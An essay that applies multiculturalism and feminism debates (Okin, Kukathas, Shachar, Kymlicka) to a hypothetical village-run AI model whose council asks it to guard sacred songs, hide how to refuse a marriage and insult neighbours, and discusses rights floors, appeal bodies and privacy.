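The 2001 talk *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* argued that anyone claiming rights for a group should make sure its women are consulted, not just its elders. It also called on groups seeking official recognition to reform their teaching and practices to meet basic standards of equality between men and women.

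The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, calls such a precondition "impractical, dangerous, and counterproductive". He points to Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show boys at school how they wished to be treated. An outsider who saw only subordination would have misunderstood them. Pressure can also backfire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cécile Laborde argues that banning headscarves in French state schools encourages some parents to move their daughters to religious schools. These are good objections to Okin's remedy, but they don't refute most of her diagnosis.

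### Freedom to leave

Chandran Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, accepts much of that diagnosis, including that elites usually dominate groups and that families often bully daughters into marriage. But he doesn't trust the state to fix this, because people who can capture power in a village are also better placed than its weaker members to capture power in a government. He cites Australian governments that took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families and placed them in white foster homes, mostly with good intentions but with terrible results.

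Kukathas therefore thinks the state should neither support nor reform cultural groups. A group's authority depends on its members going along with it, and they must always be free to leave. If parents force their daughter to marry and she appeals to a court, the court should annul the marriage. The community can try to live by its customs, but it can't expect the wider society to enforce them against her.

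Okin replies that people may go along with a custom because they lack power or have learned since birth to think little of themselves. A family can also make it extremely hard for a daughter to reach a court. In her talk, Okin adds the economist Albert Hirschman's argument that the terms on which people can leave affect how much influence they have if they stay. A wife who would be destitute after a divorce has less say in her marriage than a husband who would not.

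Kukathas answers that dismissing a woman's preferences as the product of her upbringing also denies her a voice. This objection is fair when women know their options and stay, but less convincing when a woman has never heard that she could refuse.

### Two authorities

A woman who leaves her community can lose her family, her faith and her home. *Individual Vulnerability and Cultural Transformation*, a review of Ayelet Shachar's work, describes vulnerable members who want to keep both their culture and their rights, and who would lose a critical part of their identity if they left. A right to leave lets them keep only one or the other. In *The Puzzle of Interlocking Power Hierarchies*, Shachar criticises defenders of multicultural policies for overlooking how an arrangement that is fair between groups can harm people within them.

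She proposes that the state and the group share authority over people who belong to both. In the chapter *Transformative accommodation* from her 2001 book, she argues that the two should compete for these people's loyalty, which would give each a reason to treat them better. For example, a religious court might decide whether a couple is married under religious law, while a civil court divides their property. If women could take part of a dispute elsewhere, religious judges who wanted to keep their influence would have a reason to listen to them.

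However, competition helps only members who can realistically use the alternative. A woman whose brothers drive her everywhere may never reach the civil court. The two courts may also influence each other. *Transforming Transformative Accommodation*, a study of Palestinian-Muslim wives' maintenance claims in Israel's sharia and civil family courts, contends that transformation is "a bidirectional process". If so, a reformer can't assume that the state's court will stay the same while the religious one improves.

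### Three requests to one assistant

None of the four philosophers was writing about AI systems, but their principles suggest answers to the council's requests:

| | Keep sacred songs from outsiders | Hide how to refuse a marriage | Write contempt for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kymlicka | Yes, as an external protection | No, this is an internal restriction | No, this protects nobody |
| Okin | Yes, if women had a say | No, and girls should learn about their rights | No, the neighbours have equal dignity |
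| Kukathas | Yes, for recordings the village holds | The village may try, but nobody has to help | Nobody has to help |
| Shachar | Yes, with a way to challenge the decision | No, she needs access to both authorities | No, the village has no authority over the neighbours |

All four would probably let the village keep its songs private, since outsiders lose little by not hearing them. They would disagree more about a copy in a museum. Kukathas doesn't think culture justifies special exemptions or protections, so the village would need an ordinary legal claim to get the copy back. Kymlicka's theory could support a law that gave the village a claim to it.

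The council also has to say who counts as an outsider. If it excludes a singer's granddaughter because her mother married a man from the next valley, but admits the children of men who married women from there, its request resembles the Santa Clara Pueblo's membership rule. Kymlicka and Okin would have reason to object. The assistant can protect the songs without adopting that definition. The council could let every descendant of the singers apply, or have the women who traditionally lead the burials decide who is admitted.

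The theories disagree most about the marriage request, and it matters who runs the assistant. If a company hosts it, even Kukathas gives the council no right to the company's help. But if the village runs its own model, he would probably want the state to leave the village alone. Okin would want the state to make clear that forced marriage is unacceptable, preferably through education but through punishment where necessary. Kymlicka would object to the restriction, but he thinks it is still hard to decide which institutions should enforce human rights, even when people agree on the rights.

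Kukathas's position is hard to maintain here. He says that a group's authority depends on its members' acquiescence and their freedom to leave. A woman can't use a freedom that her only adviser hides from her, and her silence is very weak evidence that she accepts the custom. His distrust of the state may still be a reason not to send in officials, but it doesn't support the council's instruction.

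Okin's emphasis on education might lead a developer to have the assistant tell every young woman how to refuse an arranged marriage. This could be insulting, because arranged marriages aren't necessarily forced, and many people want their parents' help in finding a spouse. Kukathas describes a harder case, a bride who doesn't want to marry but sincerely believes it is her duty. If the assistant repeatedly urged her to reconsider, it would be substituting its judgement for hers.

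The assistant should therefore answer fully when a woman asks, and raise the subject itself only if she seems to be in danger. It can explain the elders' view, the law on consent, and where she could find help. It should also explain any ways to refuse without leaving, such as asking an aunt to speak to her parents. Including these options addresses Shachar's concern, because a woman who hears only about shelters in the city may think she has to choose between this husband and her whole family.

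No theory entitles the council to help with insulting its neighbours. Kymlicka minimally defines justice between ethnic and cultural groups as the absence of oppression and humiliation. A village that asks for protection on this ground can't consistently ask for help in humiliating someone else. Kukathas's appeal to acquiescence doesn't cover the neighbours, because they never joined the village and can't leave it. A company can decline to write an insulting verse, even though Kukathas might oppose letting a state ban every such verse.

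The refusal should be narrow. If the neighbours took the village's pasture, the assistant should help the council write an angry complaint, since it would accuse them of something they did. It could also translate an old song that mocks the next valley, with a note on its history, for someone studying the archive, because the translation records what earlier singers thought. It should refuse to write new verses calling everyone in the valley dirty, because they would neither address something people did nor record past attitudes.

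### What the machine adds

Communities have usually relied on people to enforce customs, and people make exceptions. An aunt might tell her niece that a good daughter obeys, then mention a cousin who refused and still comes to family dinners. An assistant instructed to recite the rule may recite it every time. A community council that gives this instruction might make the custom stricter while believing it is preserving it, because it has removed the discretion that made the custom bearable.

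The assistant also talks to people alone. This can help a woman who would be ashamed to ask anyone she knows, and it reaches the private life that Okin thinks public rules miss. But privacy can also hide abuse. If an elder tells a village meeting that women can't refuse a marriage, someone may contradict him. If the assistant tells 300 women the same thing separately, each may assume she is the only one who was told this, and nobody may notice the pattern.

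If the council can read the assistant's records, a woman's question about refusing could reach her father before she has decided what to do, even though the conversation may have felt private. An assistant that answered honestly but reported her question might be more dangerous than one that didn't answer. The assistant should tell her plainly who can read the conversation before she asks anything sensitive.

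The problem is worst where the assistant is the only source of advice in the community's language. A woman who reads English can ask another chatbot or look up the law herself, but her younger sister, who left school at twelve, may have only the village's assistant. Kukathas's freedom to leave and Shachar's competing authorities both require somewhere else to turn, which the sister may not have. General-purpose models are often weak in small languages. That is a good reason for a village to build its own system, but it also makes whatever the system leaves out harder to find elsewhere. The case for making the assistant answer honestly is therefore stronger when people have fewer alternatives.

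### A floor of human rights

One safeguard is a set of basic rights that no community can instruct an AI system to violate. Under the UN's 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, people may marry only with their free and full consent. A safeguard based on this right would block the marriage request. It would also have a public source, unlike a developer's own fixed rules, so people could check whether the developer was applying it fairly.

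The Declaration would need some adaptation. Okin points out in her talk that the Declaration treats rights mainly as claims against states, although the people who hurt women are often husbands, boyfriends or fathers. An AI system's floor would have to cover private harm as well, such as a father using the system to track his daughter's phone. The floor would also leave many questions open. For example, a right to free consent doesn't settle how often an assistant may mention a mother's hopes for a wedding before persuasion becomes pressure.

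The most serious objection to a minimum standard of individual rights is that it imposes outsiders' values. Kymlicka quotes the legal scholar Shelley Wright's account of critics who connect human rights to a "white, Euro-centric, male, bourgeois culture" and to colonialism. He thinks these critics are partly right, because enforcing individual rights can make matters worse where a state has taken a people's land or suppressed its language and has not corrected those wrongs. But he also thinks that once relations between groups are reasonably just, ignoring human rights leaves a community's weak members at the mercy of its powerful ones.

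The objection also assumes the community has one opinion. A young woman who wants to refuse a marriage belongs to the village as much as the elders do, so answering her doesn't simply put foreign values above local ones. Okin notes that activists from poorer countries supported the 1995 Beijing conference's declaration that states must protect human rights whatever their cultural systems. Homi Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, criticises Okin but says that liberalism is not such a "foreign" value for many post-colonial peoples. In *Multiculturalism without Culture*, the philosopher Anne Phillips worried that anxiety about cultural imperialism was making it hard for feminists to call any practice oppressive.

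These replies support having a floor, but they don't show that a company alone should interpret it. A company that took a village's songs for training data without permission has little standing to lecture the council about rights. A fairer arrangement would bind both sides, so that the council couldn't hide the law on consent from women and the company couldn't use the songs without the village's agreement. A panel that included people from comparable communities could decide disputed cases. This would be slower than leaving them to the company's staff, and the panel might be stricter than some villages would like or looser than some rights groups would like. Limiting the floor to a few rules would reduce the number of disputes.

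### A member's own wishes

The assistant can resolve many conflicts without ruling on anyone's rights by putting a member's stated wishes ahead of the community's default. If a woman asks it to stop mentioning marriage, it should stop. The Re³Culture study suggests that asking her about her values is also more reliable than guessing them from her culture.

Following a person's stated wishes has limits. A woman may not feel free to say what she wants the first time, so the assistant should let her change her answer later without explaining why. Some wishes are dangerous, such as an eating-disorder forum member's request for encouragement to stop eating. One person's wishes also can't override other people's claims. A villager doesn't get a sacred recording simply by asking for it, because the burial singers have an interest in it too.

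An assistant that follows individual wishes can also weaken something the community values. If enough people turn off reminders about a shared fast, the fast may fade. Kymlicka would let the village protect the fast from employers who refuse time off, but he would not let it force members to keep fasting. The council can still try to persuade members, and the assistant can explain the fast's importance to anyone who asks.

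### Somewhere else to ask

With private access to another system, the younger sister could get a second opinion without leaving the village. The assistant could connect her to a general-purpose model through a translator, or to a staffed helpline, without telling the council. Developers should test this with people who share phones, because a notification or an entry in the chat history could expose her.

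The council might reasonably worry that such access brings back the outside influence it built the assistant to avoid. The other system may also give poor advice, such as by misunderstanding an indirect question or telling her to cut off relatives whose support she needs. But she would be choosing to consult it, and the village's assistant could still give its own answer. Cost may be the harder problem, since somebody has to pay for good translation in a language with few speakers.

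Private access to help probably protects a frightened person better than a right to complain does, because she doesn't have to win an argument with her elders first. But only someone with the power to change the assistant's instructions can stop it from misleading the next woman.

### An appeal outside the leadership

An appeal body could include a midwife, a lawyer and women chosen by other women in the village. People in the next valley should be able to complain to it too, since the assistant's output can harm them and they have no vote in the village. A body picked entirely by the council would be open to the elite capture that Táíwò describes, while one picked by an outside organisation might know little about the village. Bhabha thinks Okin's suggestion of bringing "non-co-opted" younger women into negotiations smacks a little of "divide and rule". Letting women choose their own representatives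 would partly answer his objection, though powerful families could still influence the choice.

The body needs to act quickly, because a decision in six months is useless if the wedding is three weeks away. It could suspend a disputed instruction immediately and rule on it later. For the marriage request, a mistaken suspension would show some women options they didn't want, but a mistaken refusal to suspend could leave someone in a marriage she never agreed to. For the sacred songs, a mistaken suspension would do more harm, because nobody can recall a recording once it has spread. The body should keep the songs private until it has decided.

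An appeal can also expose the person who makes it, so the body should accept complaints from a midwife or teacher on someone else's behalf. It should be able to test the assistant, too, by asking questions a young woman might ask. This would catch a pattern of misleading answers without waiting for a victim to come forward.

### Governments that speak for a culture

Governments also claim to speak for cultures. In her talk, Okin says that India, Bangladesh, Iraq, Jordan, Morocco and Israel were among the countries that had expressed reservations about the UN's convention on discrimination against women, particularly its article on equal rights in marriage and divorce. Most of the countries with reservations gave cultural or religious reasons. She also cites research by a lawyer, Joe Paul, who found that such reasons were more likely to be accepted in treaties when they concerned women's unequal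 treatment than when they concerned other issues. Okin gives racial discrimination and whaling as examples of other issues. This suggests that cultural exemptions may succeed partly because the people they harm have little power.

Okin's account of an Indian divorce case shows how a government can choose whose version of a culture to adopt. After about forty years of marriage, a successful lawyer divorced his wife, who had raised five children and was left without an income. India's Supreme Court ordered him to support her. Many Muslims objected that a Hindu majority should not interpret Muslim law, and in 1986 the government passed a law that, as Okin describes it, overturned the judgment. Indian courts later interpreted that law more favourably for divorced women. The protesters had a serious point about majority power, but the woman who had gone to court was also a Muslim, and treating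 the protesters' view as the community's excluded hers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that leaders may exaggerate how united their group is to strengthen their case for special treatment. Governments have the same incentive and far more power to silence dissenters. A villager who dislikes the council's assistant may be able to use another one, but a citizen may have no lawful alternative in the country if the government makes every company follow its account of the national culture.

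Kymlicka's distinction also applies to what governments ask of foreign companies. A government that asks a company to support the country's languages, or to keep citizens' health records in the country, is mainly seeking protection from a powerful outsider. A government that orders the company to hide the grounds for divorce is restricting its own people. Some requests do both. Health records that stay in the country are harder for a foreign firm to exploit, but they may be easier for the country's own police to read.

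National rules can also harm smaller cultures within the country. Kymlicka lists language policy among the ways a state can disempower a minority while respecting its members' individual rights. A state could do this with AI by requiring every public assistant to use the national language and teach "national values". Members of a minority would still have the right to speak and vote, but the older ones might lose the only health adviser they understand. A government that demands respect for its culture from foreign companies has a weak case for denying the same respect to a people inside its borders.

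Andhra Pradesh's government is responsible for agriculture, so it can direct a farming assistant towards natural pest control as a matter of ordinary policy, without claiming that all its farmers share this aim. A claim that an aim is part of a community's culture needs different evidence. A company should find out whether women, minorities and dissenters can publicly dispute the claim, and whether they do. Their silence is not evidence that they agree if the government jails people for disagreeing.

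A company may then have to choose between obeying the order and leaving the country. Obeying may help the government mislead women about their rights, but if the company leaves, the same women may lose advice on pregnancy that nobody else offers in their language. Where the law allows, the company could keep the medical service and tell users that it can't discuss divorce. That would still fail a woman who needed to know her rights, but at least she would know to ask someone else.
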